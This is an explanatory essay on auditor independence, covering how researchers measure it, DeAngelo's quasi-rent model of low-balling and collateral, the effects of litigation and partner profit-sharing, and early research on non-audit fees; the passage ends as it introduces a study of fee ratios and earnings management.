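# Client importance, fee dependence and auditor independence

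## What auditor independence is and how researchers measure it

Auditor independence is an auditor's freedom from any obligation to, or interest in, the company whose accounts it examines. Investors and banks rely on audited accounts because someone other than the company's managers has checked them, but the company pays for the audit. If one company supplies a large share of an auditor's income, the auditor has a reason to be lenient with it. Accounting researchers have tried for more than forty years to find out whether auditors act on that reason. They cannot observe this directly, so they rely on indirect measures, and much of their disagreement comes from using different ones.

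### The audit and who pays for it

A company's management prepares its financial statements. In an audit, an outside accounting firm examines those statements and gives a published opinion on whether they are free of material misstatements, meaning errors or frauds large enough to matter to a reader. For more than 90 years, US federal law has required listed companies to have their accounts audited, according to the *Investor Bulletin* (2025) of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress set up to oversee these companies' auditors.

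The auditor studies the company's internal controls, inspects books and records, asks questions, and confirms facts with outsiders. An auditor who is still not satisfied can require the company to change its statements or decline to issue the standard report, according to *All About Auditors* (2002) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. If the company makes the changes, a reader of the final accounts and the clean opinion usually cannot tell that the auditor required them.

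In the United States, a committee of the company's board chooses the auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, makes this audit committee directly responsible for the auditor's "appointment, compensation, retention and oversight", as quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Adopts Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*. So the managers who prepared the accounts do not formally hire or dismiss the firm that checks them. The company still pays the auditor, though, and the SEC's rule, *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, covers the auditor's funding as well as its selection. In 1978, a commission of the American accountants' institute had already concluded that an auditor hired and paid by the client could not, in practice, be completely independent.

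### Independence in fact and in appearance

Independence in fact is a state of mind in which the auditor judges the accounts on the evidence, regardless of what the client prefers. Independence in appearance means that outsiders who knew the circumstances would conclude that the auditor has that state of mind. US law requires both. Under the general standard in the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), the SEC will not recognise an auditor as independent if the auditor is incapable of objective and impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would think so. The Center for Audit Quality (2021), an organisation of the audit profession, noted that the SEC did not change this standard when it amended its more detailed rules.

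The SEC defends the second half of the standard, in a release on independence, by appealing to the purpose of an audit. It argues that investors who doubt the auditor get little confidence from the opinion and become less willing to buy the company's shares. An older argument also supports this half of the standard, and I find it stronger in some ways.

Cook (1950), an SEC official, warned that the influences on an accountant's judgment are most dangerous when the accountant does not notice them. An honest and skilled auditor can therefore lack independence without knowing it. In that case, even the auditor's sincere testimony is weak evidence of independence, and a regulator can rely only on the circumstances.

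Researchers mostly fold independence into a wider idea, audit quality. Linda DeAngelo, whose 1981 theory underlies most of this literature, defined it as the "market assessed joint probability" that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it, as Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, quote her. The joint probability is a product:

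P(discover and report) = P(discover) × P(report, given discovery)

Whether an auditor discovers a breach depends on its skill and effort, and whether it then reports the breach depends on its independence. Suppose one auditor finds 80% of breaches and reports half of those, while a less able auditor finds 40% and reports them all. Both have an audit quality of 0.4 (0.8 × 0.5 and 0.4 × 1). Only the first has an independence problem, but an outsider who counts unreported breaches cannot tell which auditor that is.

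Other definitions focus on the finished accounts. DeFond and Zhang (2014), in *A review of archival auditing research*, define higher audit quality as greater assurance of high financial reporting quality, and they concede that this is hard to separate from the company's own character and systems. Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, go further and define quality as the accuracy and reliability with which audits identify material misstatements. They discuss the objection that an auditor who does no work and signs a clean opinion will usually be right, because most companies' accounts contain no material misstatement. Independence raises a similar problem, since a compliant auditor looks identical to a strict one until a client has something to hide.

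### What studies observe instead

One indirect measure of independence is whether the auditor issues a going-concern opinion, an audit report that states substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business for the next year. Clients dislike these opinions and often change auditors after receiving one, so issuing one to a valuable client tests whether the auditor will risk losing it. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found such opinions in only 3.8% of 6,747 audits of American companies for fiscal 1996. They therefore limited this part of the study to 2,439 companies with a loss or negative operating cash flow, where the rate was 9.2%.

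Nobody knows how many of those companies deserved the warning. Researchers control for the likelihood of bankruptcy, past losses and debt, but the auditor may have seen a refinancing plan that is not in the data. A warning is also not always a sign of a good audit. In a working paper that compared public measures with the findings of PCAOB inspectors, Aobdia found more deficiencies in audits that ended in a going-concern opinion. He interpreted this as a disclaimer effect, in which an auditor may hope that the warning itself will protect it.

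Researchers can measure discretionary accruals at healthy companies too. Accruals are the difference between earnings and cash flow. Sales on credit raise them, and costs that use no cash this year, such as depreciation, lower them. Managers have to estimate many accruals, which gives them room to make earnings look better. Discretionary accruals are the part that a statistical model cannot explain from the company's business. In the usual model, which goes back to Jones (1991), researchers estimate how accruals vary with revenue growth and with property and equipment among companies in the same industry.

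Take an invented company with $100 million of assets at the start of the year. It reports earnings of $10 million and an operating cash flow of $4 million. Its revenue grew by $40 million and it owns $50 million of property and equipment. Say that accruals in its industry typically rise by 10 cents for each dollar of new revenue and fall by 4 cents for each dollar of equipment (the full model has a further small term, here set to zero):

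- Total accruals: $10m − $4m = $6m
- Expected accruals: (0.10 × $40m) − (0.04 × $50m) = $2m
- Discretionary accruals: $6m − $2m = $4m, or 4% of assets

A researcher would count the $4 million as a possible sign that management inflated earnings and the auditor let it. But the company may simply have made large, genuine sales in December and be waiting for payment. Or management may have wanted $7 million and the auditor forced it down to $4 million, in which case the $4 million is what remained after a strict audit. A good part of the residual is also probably the model's error. Among the 4,952 companies for which Reynolds and Francis could calculate the measure, the average discretionary accrual, ignoring its sign, was 8.7% of assets, more than twice the figure in the example, and it seems unlikely that the typical company was manipulating its accounts on that scale.

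A restatement is closer to direct evidence because the company withdraws and corrects accounts it has published, which means the audited version was wrong. It still does not show whether the auditor missed the error or tolerated it. Doxey and colleagues report that material restatements in the United States have been low since 2007 compared with a common 5% rule of thumb, while PCAOB inspectors were finding deficiencies at a rate of 46%. They conclude that audits are better than their reputation. They may be right, but a restatement rate leaves out misstatements that nobody discovered.

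The last group of measures uses investors' reactions. Researchers measure how much a share price moves for a given earnings surprise, since investors should respond less to numbers they distrust. They also look at how the price moves when a company changes auditors. These reactions reflect independence in appearance, because investors cannot see inside the audit either. Simunic and Stein describe a study by Nichols and Smith of 51 companies that moved between the eight largest audit firms and smaller ones. As expected, prices rose for moves to a large firm and fell for moves away, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

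### Which measures track bad audits

In *Measuring Audit Quality*, Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021) checked these proxies against specific accusations. They read 141 SEC enforcement releases and 153 class-action complaints against auditors, excluding dismissed suits, and coded what each auditor had allegedly done wrong. The most common charge was gathering too little evidence, with 200 cases, while 122 cases alleged a lack of independence from the client. For comparison, they used companies where regulators or investors had pursued management but not the auditor. They then tested which of 14 common measures predicted each of the six most frequent charges.

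Restatements predicted all six. Total accruals also predicted all six when tested alone, but only one when the regression included the other measures. Discretionary accruals, the basis for much of the evidence on client importance, predicted none, a result the paper reports in a footnote. For studies of independence, Rajgopal and colleagues recommend restatements and the ratio of audit fees to everything the client pays its auditor.

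The benchmark has its own faults. Nearly all the cases ended in settlements, so the charges remain allegations. The SEC also chooses whom to pursue. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that it charged the auditor in only 93 of 533 cases of misrepresented accounts and named the largest firms less often than others. Aobdia's *Do Practitioner Assessments Agree with Academic Proxies for Audit Quality?* is therefore a useful check, because it used confidential inspection records and reached a similar view of restatements. Of fifteen academic measures, three were associated with the deficiencies that both the PCAOB and the audit firms' internal reviewers found: restatements, audit fees, and a company's tendency to just reach or beat zero earnings.

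Inspection results are hard to compare over time, however. Deficiency rates at the largest firms have since fallen sharply. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) interprets the decline as progress. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance of such a shift occurring randomly and asks whether the inspectors' methods or the regulator's attitude changed instead.

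### How important is one client?

All of these measures describe the outcome. The suspected cause is client importance, the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client:

Client importance = fees from the client ÷ total fees of the firm, office or partner

Strictly, an auditor that loses a client loses only the client-specific quasi-rent, which is the fee minus the costs the auditor avoids by no longer serving that client. Outsiders cannot see those costs, so studies use fees or a substitute for fees.

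A client's measured importance depends heavily on whether it is compared with the business of the whole firm, one office or one partner. Reynolds and Francis calculated that the largest client of each of the then Big Five accounting firms made up less than 0.2% of the firm's business, while clients averaged around 8% of the business of their engagement office, the local office that contracts with the client, runs the audit and signs the report. Losing one client has little effect on a national firm, but an office may have to cut staff, and its partners may earn less. A client can make up an even larger share of the business of an individual partner who has only a few clients.

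Reynolds and Francis calculated both percentages from the logarithm of each client's sales, because American companies did not yet publish their audit fees in 1996. Logged sales track fees fairly well across companies but understate the differences between them. In an office with one client that sells $10 billion a year and nine that sell $100 million each, the large client accounts for 92% of the sales but only about 13% of the logged sales. Its true share of fees would probably lie somewhere between. The 8% average is also largely fixed by arithmetic. The shares within each office add up to 100%, so 6,747 companies in 499 offices must average 7.4%, however unequal the shares are. The tests depend on how much the shares vary, and they ranged from nearly zero to 100%, in an office with a single listed client. The totals leave out private clients, which makes listed ones look more important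 than they are.

### Leniency or strictness

Fee dependence is the incentive an auditor has to please a client because losing the client would mean losing its fees. If this incentive makes auditors lenient, they would issue fewer going-concern opinions to more important clients than to comparable but less important ones, and would accept larger discretionary accruals from them.

The opposite prediction is that auditors report more conservatively on important clients, because failed audits of large clients attract more attention and larger lawsuits. Reynolds and Francis note that a claim for just a 10% fall in General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. They also cite evidence that offices involved in audits the SEC judged deficient had more trouble keeping and winning clients than the same firm's other offices. Consistent with this prediction,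 they found that auditors gave important clients more warnings and less room to manage earnings.

Theory alone cannot show which of the two incentives is stronger, because they affect different people. The local office gets most of the benefit of keeping a client, while the whole firm pays for a lawsuit. A partner willing to take risks could keep the fee and leave colleagues elsewhere with much of the risk, unless the firm shares profits widely or screens out risky clients.

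A finding of no difference is hard to interpret because the two incentives may cancel each other out. Reynolds and Francis also assume that auditors report objectively on their smaller clients, and test whether they treat the larger ones differently. If auditors are somewhat lenient towards all their clients, this comparison will not detect it.

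## DeAngelo's theory of when one client can sway an auditor

Linda DeAngelo published two papers in 1981 that explain what an auditor loses when a client leaves, and when that loss is large enough to outweigh the reasons to report honestly. One paper, on audit fees, addresses regulators' worry that auditors who won new clients by bidding below cost might go easy on them afterwards to keep them and recover the early loss. Barua, Lennox and Raghunandan (2019), in *Are audit fees discounted in initial year audit engagements?*, trace this worry to a 1977 US Senate report. DeAngelo agreed that auditors would bid below cost, but denied that the low bids were what threatened their independence. In the other paper, *Auditor size and audit quality* (1981), she used the same account of fees to argue that large audit firms are more independent than small ones.

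### Where quasi-rents come from

An auditor that takes on a new client has to learn how the company's business, accounting and internal controls work, and how far it can trust the people who run them. The client has costs of its own when it changes auditors. Its managers spend time comparing bids and then have to explain the company's systems to a new team. Chu, Simunic and colleagues (2014), in *Transaction Costs and Competition among Audit Firms in Local Markets*, restate DeAngelo's pricing model with both kinds of cost. A simple version, in which nothing changes from year to year, needs four quantities:

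- A, the cost of the audit in a normal year
- K, the start-up cost, which a new auditor bears in its first year only
- C, the switching cost, which the client bears if it changes auditors
- r, the interest rate

In DeAngelo's model, all auditors are equally good and have the same costs, but one already has the client. That auditor's first fee is F1, and its fee in every later year is F.

A client that stays pays F this year. A client that leaves pays C plus the new auditor's first fee, and from next year it pays F again, because the new auditor is by then an incumbent too. So the incumbent can raise its fee until staying and leaving cost the same:

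F = F1 + C

Meanwhile, auditors competing for a new client bid the first fee down until the engagement only just breaks even. The loss in the first year then equals the present value of the later gains:

(A + K) − F1 = (F − A) ÷ r

Substituting F − C for F1 and solving for F gives:

F = A + r(K + C) ÷ (1 + r)

Let A = 100, K = 50 and C = 10, in thousands of dollars, with r = 10%. The later fee, F, is 100 + (0.1 × 60 ÷ 1.1) = 105.45, so the client-specific quasi-rent (F − A) is 5.45 a year. The first fee is 95.45 and the first audit costs 150, so the auditor starts with a loss of 54.55. Bidding below the first year's cost is called low-balling. At 10% interest, 5.45 a year for ever is worth 54.55, which offsets the initial loss, so the auditor earns only a normal return over the whole engagement.

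The auditor's stake in the client is much larger than one year's quasi-rent of 5.45, which is about 5% of the annual fee. At the start of any later year, before work begins, the quasi-rents still to come are worth 60 (5.45 for the current year and 54.55 for the rest), or more than half a year's fee. The 60 equals K + C, the total cost of replacing the incumbent auditor.

A regulator can make it harder to dismiss an auditor, for example by requiring the company to explain the dismissal publicly. Suppose this raises C from 10 to 40. The client is then less likely to leave, but by the same formula the auditor loses 90 instead of 60 if it does. The model alone does not determine which effect is larger.

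Chu and colleagues argue that K and C are higher for large clients because few local offices have enough suitable staff to take one on. Among American listed companies from 2000 to 2011, they found that fees rose steadily as the number of offices large enough to serve the client fell. This fits DeAngelo's explanation of pricing power but does not show how large K and C are. Chu and colleagues did not measure these costs directly and knew of no earlier research that had. If K and C grow faster than the fee as clients get larger, measuring client importance by share of fees understates a big client's share of the quasi-rents.

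### Why low-balling is not itself the threat

Two auditors might each be starting their fifth year with a client like the one above. One won the client with a bid of 95.45, and the other faced no competition and charged the full 150 in its first year. If either auditor gives an honest report and the client leaves, that auditor loses quasi-rents worth 60, regardless of what it earned in year one. The quasi-rents cause both low-balling and the temptation to be lenient, so the two tend to occur together, but low-balling does not cause the temptation.

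Barua and colleagues make a similar point about the regulators' argument, saying that the early loss is a sunk cost that a rational auditor would ignore. Real auditors may still take it into account, since a partner who persuaded colleagues to accept the low bid might feel some pressure to show that it paid off. Experiments are better suited than theory to testing this.

Banning low bids could even increase the threat to independence. In the example, a rule that the first fee must cover the first year's cost would set F1 at 150. The incumbent could then charge 160 in later years, because a client that left would have to pay 150 plus a switching cost of 10. The quasi-rent would rise from 5.45 to 60 a year, and the auditor's stake at the start of a later year would rise from 60 to 660. These figures are an upper limit, since auditors who could not compete on the first fee would presumably compete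 in other ways, such as by offering free advice or promising lower fees later.

In *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors*, Arruñada (1999) uses this argument, which he credits to DeAngelo, against the restrictions on discounts that Austria, Belgium, Portugal, Greece and Italy then had. He compares low-balling to the free telephone that comes with a mobile contract. The customer would be tied to the operator either way, and operators give the telephone away because they compete for the profits that the tie will bring. Arruñada also suspects that the profession complains about low-balling more to protect its profits than its independence.

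Recent evidence makes it less clear that auditors discount the first audit at all. Barua and colleagues looked at 34 studies published between 2011 and 2018, and 27 reported a significant discount. But American companies only have to disclose the fee of the auditor who signs the annual report, and the previous auditor has often done part of that year's work, such as reviewing the quarterly accounts. The new auditor's fee for part of a year then looks like a discounted fee for a full year. In their own sample of 3,102 first-year audits, only 38% of the companies disclosed both auditors' fees. After Barua and colleagues corrected for the missing months, first-year fees were higher than normal.

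This is evidence against the simple model, in which the first fee is always lower than later ones by C, but it is weaker evidence against low-balling. In the example the visible discount is 10 while the loss is 54.55, and an auditor could charge 120 in the first year, more than its later fee, and still lose 30 on the audit. Fee data do not include the auditor's costs, so they are not enough to establish whether auditors low-ball. The threat to independence would remain even if auditors did not low-ball. As with the ban, a client that expects no discount elsewhere is easier to overcharge, and its auditor would lose more if the client left.

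### The other clients as collateral

In her second paper, DeAngelo moves from an auditor with one client to an auditor with many. Companies pay for an independent audit because investors trust it. If investors learn that an auditor has covered up for one client, its opinion becomes less valuable to the others, and some of them will leave or insist on lower fees. The quasi-rents from its other clients therefore serve as collateral, which the auditor puts at risk whenever it is lenient to one. An auditor with more clients has more to lose, so DeAngelo concluded that larger firms are more independent, even if they are no more skilled.

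The argument can take the form of a condition. What follows is an illustration with invented numbers and does not come from her papers. Let q be the value of the quasi-rents from the client in question and Q the value of those from all other clients. An honest report loses the client with probability p. Leniency comes to light with probability d, and the auditor then loses a share λ of its other quasi-rents. Honesty pays if:

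d × λ × Q ≥ p × q

Suppose there is a 10% chance that leniency comes to light, that the auditor would then lose half of its quasi-rents from other clients (Q), and that an honest report has a 50% chance of losing the client's own quasi-rents (q). The expected loss is 0.05Q from leniency and 0.5q from honesty, so leniency is unprofitable only if Q is more than ten times q. If all clients are the same size, the auditor needs more than ten others. Leniency therefore becomes profitable once a client accounts for more than one eleventh, or about 9%, of the auditor's total quasi-rents.

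The 9% depends heavily on the three assumptions:

| Chance that leniency comes to light (d) | Share of other quasi-rents lost (λ) | Chance that honesty loses the client (p) | Equal clients needed besides this one | Largest safe share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 10 | 9% |
| 10% | 100% | 50% | 5 | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 2 | 33% |
| 2% | 50% | 50% | 50 | 2% |
| 10% | 5% | 50% | 100 | 1% |

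Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities, so the theory does not provide a threshold that a regulator could write into a rule. It does imply that a larger share means more temptation, other things equal, and it gives a rough sense of scale. The largest client's share of a Big Five firm, under 0.2%, is safe in every row of the table, while the average client's share of its local office, around 8%, is safe in three rows and unsafe in two.

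The weakest part of the argument is probably the assumption about λ. DeAngelo's conclusion about large firms requires the loss from an exposed failure to grow with the size of the firm, as it would if the failure damaged the firm's name everywhere. But the failure might drive away only clients who know the partners involved or who work in the same industry. A firm with 5,000 clients might then lose 20, the same number as a firm with 500. In that case λ is ten times smaller at the larger firm, and its additional clients add nothing to the collateral it stands to lose.

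If start-up and switching costs both double for every client, q and Q double too, so the condition is unchanged. A ban on low-balling (first-year discounts) also leaves the condition unchanged, because it multiplies all of an auditor's quasi-rents by the same factor, which is eleven in the example above. Arruñada is right that a ban raises the stakes with each client, but it raises the collateral in proportion. The ban does harm only in combination with something that does not grow with the quasi-rents, and lawsuits are a likely example.

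### How lawsuits can reverse the prediction

Investors who lose money on false accounts can sue the auditor. Litigation losses contributed to the 1990 bankruptcy of Laventhol & Horwath, which had been the seventh-largest accounting firm in the United States, and in 1993 the six largest firms had more than $1 billion in costs for judgments, settlements and legal defence. If L is what the auditor would lose in court once leniency comes to light, the condition becomes:

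(d × λ × Q) + (d × L) ≥ p × q

The effect depends on how fast L grows with the size of the client. Investors' losses are roughly proportional to the company's market value, whereas audit fees grow more slowly than the company does. Suppose that a company worth 100 times as much as another brings its auditor only ten times the quasi-rents. The possible loss in court then grows with the square of q. Take an auditor whose other clients are worth 40, keep the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 50%, and let L = 0.2 × q²:

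| Quasi-rents from the client (q) | Its share of the total | Expected loss from honesty | Expected loss of other clients | Expected loss in court | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | Honesty |
| 5 | 11% | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Equal |
| 10 | 20% | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Leniency |
| 20 | 33% | 10.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | Equal |
| 30 | 43% | 15.0 | 2.0 | 18.0 | Honesty |

Without lawsuits, every client above 9% could get leniency from the auditor. With lawsuits, only clients between 11% and 33% can. The auditor is honest with clients above 33% because it cannot afford the lawsuit. If damages are somewhat higher, no client can get leniency.

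An empirical researcher who fits a straight line through a pattern like this might find that important clients get more leniency, less, or neither, depending on how many large clients the sample contains. A finding that auditors are stricter with their most important clients would therefore not show that fee dependence is harmless, because the courts may have been strong enough to outweigh it in that country and period.

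An auditor also cannot lose more in court than its own wealth plus its insurance. For a small firm with a very large client, L stops growing once it is large enough to bankrupt the firm, and beyond that point the temptation grows again. Dye (1993) based a separate theory on this limit, in which large firms are more accurate because they have more wealth for plaintiffs to take. Client importance plays no role in Dye's theory, but it makes the same prediction about firm size as DeAngelo's, so evidence that large firms do better audits fits both.

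### Is there a learning curve?

Simunic and Stein called DeAngelo's argument "essentially mechanistic" because it follows entirely from two assumptions, that auditing a client costs less over time and that auditors bid competitively for new clients. They objected that nobody had demonstrated a significant learning curve in auditing. In the example, most of the quasi-rent comes from the learning curve. With K = 0, the switching cost alone would produce a quasi-rent of only 0.91 a year instead of 5.45.

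Later research gives some support to the learning curve. CPA Practice Advisor describes a study of audit-report lag, the time between the end of a company's financial year and its annual report. The study used a shorter lag as a sign that the auditor needed less work. After adjustment for other influences on the workload, the lag fell by about 6% between an auditor's first and third years with a client, about 10% by the fifth and about 16% by the ninth. The lag is a crude measure of hours worked, but it moved in the direction DeAngelo assumed. The learning seems to be spread over many years, though, and not concentrated in the first.

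The fees in the same study fit her model less well. The four largest firms charged more the longer they had a client, even as the work apparently shrank, which suggests that their quasi-rents grew. Smaller firms tended to lower their fees over time, passing on some of the savings. If this is right, quasi-rents are a bigger part of the fee at the large firms, where any one client matters least.

Simunic and Stein also complained that DeAngelo says little about why clients would want an independent auditor. They preferred a theory that starts from demand. They describe work by Dopuch and Simunic in which managers who want investors to believe them pay for an auditor with a credible name, and the credibility they need varies by company. More credible auditors should therefore be able to charge more. The early evidence was mixed. Simunic found in 1980 that the eight largest firms charged American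 clients about the same as smaller firms did, or slightly less, while Francis found in 1984 that they charged Australian clients more.

The same critics found the link between collateral and the discovery of breaches "very vague". Collateral gives an auditor a reason to report the breaches it finds. It might also give the auditor a reason to look harder, but an auditor that fears losing a client could equally decide not to look. This kind of leniency is harder to prove afterwards, which lowers d.

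### When is the threat to leave credible?

Quasi-rents give an auditor something to lose, but the client must also be willing to take them away. Magee and Tseng (1990), in *Audit Pricing and Independence*, argued that quasi-rents threaten independence only under further conditions. Some of these conditions may follow from the pricing model itself.

A client can sway its auditor only if another auditor would be more lenient. If every auditor would report the same thing, a client that dismisses an honest one pays the switching cost and gets the same report from the next. This condition probably holds fairly often. Ye (2023), in *The Theory of Auditing Economics*, points out that it is often unclear whether an accounting estimate represents a transaction fairly, which leaves room to negotiate. A client can therefore look for an auditor who sincerely takes a more favourable view, rather than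 a dishonest one.

The disagreement also has to last, because dismissing an auditor that has already signed an honest report does not change the report. The client gains from replacing the auditor only if the same issue comes up again next year, or if the client wants to show future auditors that it carries out its threats.

Finally, the client must value leniency more than any other concession the incumbent could offer. In the example, an honest auditor could try to keep its client by cutting the fee to cost, which would save the client 60 in present value compared with leaving. A client that leaves anyway must value leniency at more than 60, or about seven months of audit fees. Leniency could easily be worth more than that to a listed company whose share price depends on its reported earnings. Besides, the lower fee would benefit the shareholders, while the managers want the leniency.

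DeAngelo's model treats the client as one party. Economists who followed Rick Antle's *Auditor independence* (1984) separate the owner, the manager and the auditor, and ask whether the manager can make a private deal with the auditor at the owner's expense. Separating these parties can reverse the predicted effect of quasi-rents. Future fees reward leniency if the manager decides whether the auditor stays, but they reward honesty if the owners decide and can tell fairly reliably when an auditor has let them down.

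Lee and Gu (1998), in *Low balling, legal liability and auditor independence*, built a model of this type, in which low initial fees combined with legal liability are an efficient way to deal with the risk that the auditor and manager collude. By this reasoning, the 2002 law that put audit committees in charge of auditors should have weakened the link between fee dependence and leniency, to the extent that these committees act for shareholders rather than simply follow managers' advice.

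Other theorists have questioned whether low-balling depends on start-up and switching costs. Schatzberg and Sevcik (1994) modeled a different rationale and tested the model in laboratory markets. If they are right, an auditor could have reason to low-ball and compromise even where clients can change auditors at no cost, and K + C would understate what is at stake.

### Does reputation need a barrier to entry?

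A different objection is that competition leaves auditors with too little to lose. *The Market for Liars* (McLennan and Park, 2003) models a company that needs a loan and an auditor who finds out whether the company's condition is good or bad. A company in bad condition can offer the auditor a bribe for a favourable report. If the company later fails, an investigation reveals what the auditor knew, and an auditor who lied has to leave the industry. The smallest bribe that a reputable auditor would accept is the chance that the company fails, multiplied by the present value of the auditor's future fees. With a fee of 100 a year and a discount factor of 0.9, those future fees are worth 900, so a 50% chance of failure makes the smallest acceptable bribe 0.5 × 900 = 450.

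This is close to the honesty condition above, with λ at 100%. But an audit costs nothing to perform in this model, so the future fees are pure profit, which open competition among reputable auditors would erode. The fees survive only because newcomers cannot join the reputable group. Investors do not start to trust an auditor just because it keeps refusing bribes. McLennan and Park show that as the reputable share of the industry grows, the premium these auditors can charge eventually falls, and with it their reason to refuse bribes. Beyond a certain share, the premium is too small to keep them honest.

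They present this as a contrast with DeAngelo, but much of the disagreement comes from a difference in assumptions. In their model, an auditor and a client never deal with each other again after the audit, so client-specific quasi-rents cannot exist. DeAngelo's auditors have something to lose even without barriers to entry, because they take a loss in the first year and recover it through later quasi-rents. They make no excess profit over the whole engagement, but they can still lose those quasi-rents.

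Large audit firms seem to have both kinds of stake. Switching auditors is costly for their clients, and other firms have found it very hard to join their small group. The objection is stronger in a market where start-up costs are low and customers change suppliers easily. An inspector in such a market has little collateral in DeAngelo's sense, so its honesty would depend on a reputation that newcomers could not quickly match.

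### Whose collateral is it?

The theory treats an audit firm as a single decision maker, but a partner in a local office usually decides how to report. That partner does not own the firm's collateral, so how much of that collateral affects the decision depends on how the firm divides its profits.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 partners and 1,000 equal clients, each worth one unit of quasi-rents, and one of its offices has five of the partners and five of the clients. The probabilities are the same as before. For the firm as a whole, an honest report to one client has an expected cost of 0.5 units, while leniency has an expected cost of 0.05 × 999, or about 50 units. The firm should want honesty, since leniency has about 100 times the expected cost.

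If the office keeps all its own profits, an honest report costs each of its five partners a fifth of 0.5, or 0.10. Leniency costs each partner a fifth of what the office would lose on its four other clients, or 0.04, so each partner gains from leniency even though the firm loses enormously. If all 1,000 partners in the firm share all profits equally instead, honesty costs each partner 0.0005 and leniency costs 0.05, so honesty is better for both the partner and the firm. The partner's losses from honesty and leniency are equal when the firm pools about 55% of its profits.

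Firms have other ways to align their partners' interests with their own. They can have a second partner review the audit, or dismiss a partner whose leniency comes to light, and a regulator can bar that partner from practice. Such penalties may influence a partner more than any share of the profits. The size of their influence is largely unknown, and Ye lists audit partners' pay and the internal organisation of audit firms among the subjects that need more theoretical work.

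Pooling profits also helps only if an exposed failure hurts the whole firm. Reynolds and Francis cited evidence that it hurts the office involved more than the firm's other offices. In the extreme case, the office would lose all its other clients and the rest of the firm would lose none. The expected cost of leniency would then be 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units, against 0.5 for honesty. Leniency would be more profitable for both the partner and the firm, however the firm divided its profits, unless lawsuits or regulators added to the cost. The incentive to be lenient would depend on the client's share of the office's business, and the firm's 995 clients elsewhere would give investors no protection.

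## Studies of consulting and other non-audit fees

Non-audit services are the consulting, tax and other work that an audit firm sells to a company it also audits. During the 1990s, sales of these services grew much faster than audit sales, and regulators feared that audit firms would be lenient with the clients who bought them. When the SEC required American companies to disclose how much they paid their auditors and for which services, researchers could test that concern on thousands of companies.

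### Why the extra work might matter

Consulting usually earns a higher margin than auditing, so it can increase the quasi-rent proportionally more than it increases total fees. In the earlier example, the auditor's annual fee of 105.45 includes a quasi-rent of 5.45. Suppose the client also buys consulting for 100 a year, and the firm would save 80 in costs if it lost that work. Total fees nearly double, while the quasi-rent rises to 25.45, almost five times its previous level.

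Whether consulting fees make an auditor lenient towards a client depends on how much consulting its other clients buy. If they all buy it in the same proportion to their audit fees, the income the auditor risks losing from other clients grows by the same factor as the income it could protect by being lenient with one, and DeAngelo's theory predicts no change. Arruñada defended consulting on the related ground that it gives an audit firm a more valuable reputation to protect. On this view, the concern is a client that buys far more consulting than the others.

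Consulting also gives managers an easier way to put pressure on an auditor. Dismissing an auditor costs money and attracts attention, but a manager can cancel a consulting contract, or promise a new one, and keep the same auditor. *Auditor Independence and Earnings Quality* (Brown, Falaschetti and Orlando, 2008) lists this pressure among the main drawbacks of letting one firm do both jobs. A consulting contract can also make a bribe look legal. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) traces this possibility to Antle's 1984 theory. The paper also lists risks that have little to do with money. An auditor may have to check the results of its own firm's advice, or may come to trust managers too much after working closely with them.

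The argument in favour is that consultants learn things that help the auditors. A tax adviser who knows which subsidiaries lose money can tell the audit team where to look. Beck and colleagues argued in 1988 that the same knowledge makes the audit cheaper to perform, which raises the quasi-rent. One consulting contract could therefore increase the chance that the auditor discovers a breach and reduce the chance that it reports one. If the chance of discovery rises from 60% to 70% and the chance of reporting falls from 80% to 70%, audit quality in DeAngelo's sense, the product of the two, changes only from 0.48 to 0.49. A study of the finished accounts would find no effect, although the auditor had become less independent.

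### How the fees became public

An earlier SEC rule required companies, from September 1978, to report the non-audit services they bought from their auditors. The SEC withdrew it in 1982 on the ground that shareholders were not interested. Brown and colleagues describe a study by Glezen and Millar that found shareholders' votes on keeping the auditor hardly responded to the disclosed figures.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, non-audit services grew by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, a fourfold increase, while audits grew by 9% a year. In November 2000 the SEC prohibited auditors from providing some services, such as bookkeeping, and required companies to disclose their audit and non-audit fees in the proxy statements they send to shareholders. The disclosure requirement took effect on 5 February 2001.

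The SEC had used data in which about a quarter of audit clients bought non-audit services. In the first fee disclosures, more than 95% did, and these services made up about half of what the average company paid its auditor.

Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, an accounting professor who had served on an official panel on audit effectiveness, criticized the SEC and called the episode a failure of the regulatory process. She and her co-author argued that the SEC used the disclosures to tell companies that large non-audit fees alone meant a lack of independence. Whether or not the criticism was fair, it matters for the research, because companies that acted on that message would have bought fewer non-audit services for the sake of appearances.

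Congress went further after Enron. Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned nine broad types of service to audit clients. Knowledge at Wharton's *Do accountants who act as consultants take greater care or cut corners* lists financial systems design, valuations, actuarial work and legal advice among the banned services, and notes that tax planning remained legal. The House passed the bill by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. There was little evidence at the time, and the most prominent piece had only just appeared.

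### The dispute over managed earnings

In *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) collected the first proxy statements filed under the new fee disclosure rule from 3,074 companies outside the financial sector. They calculated each company's fee ratio, the share of its payments to the auditor that was for non-audit services.

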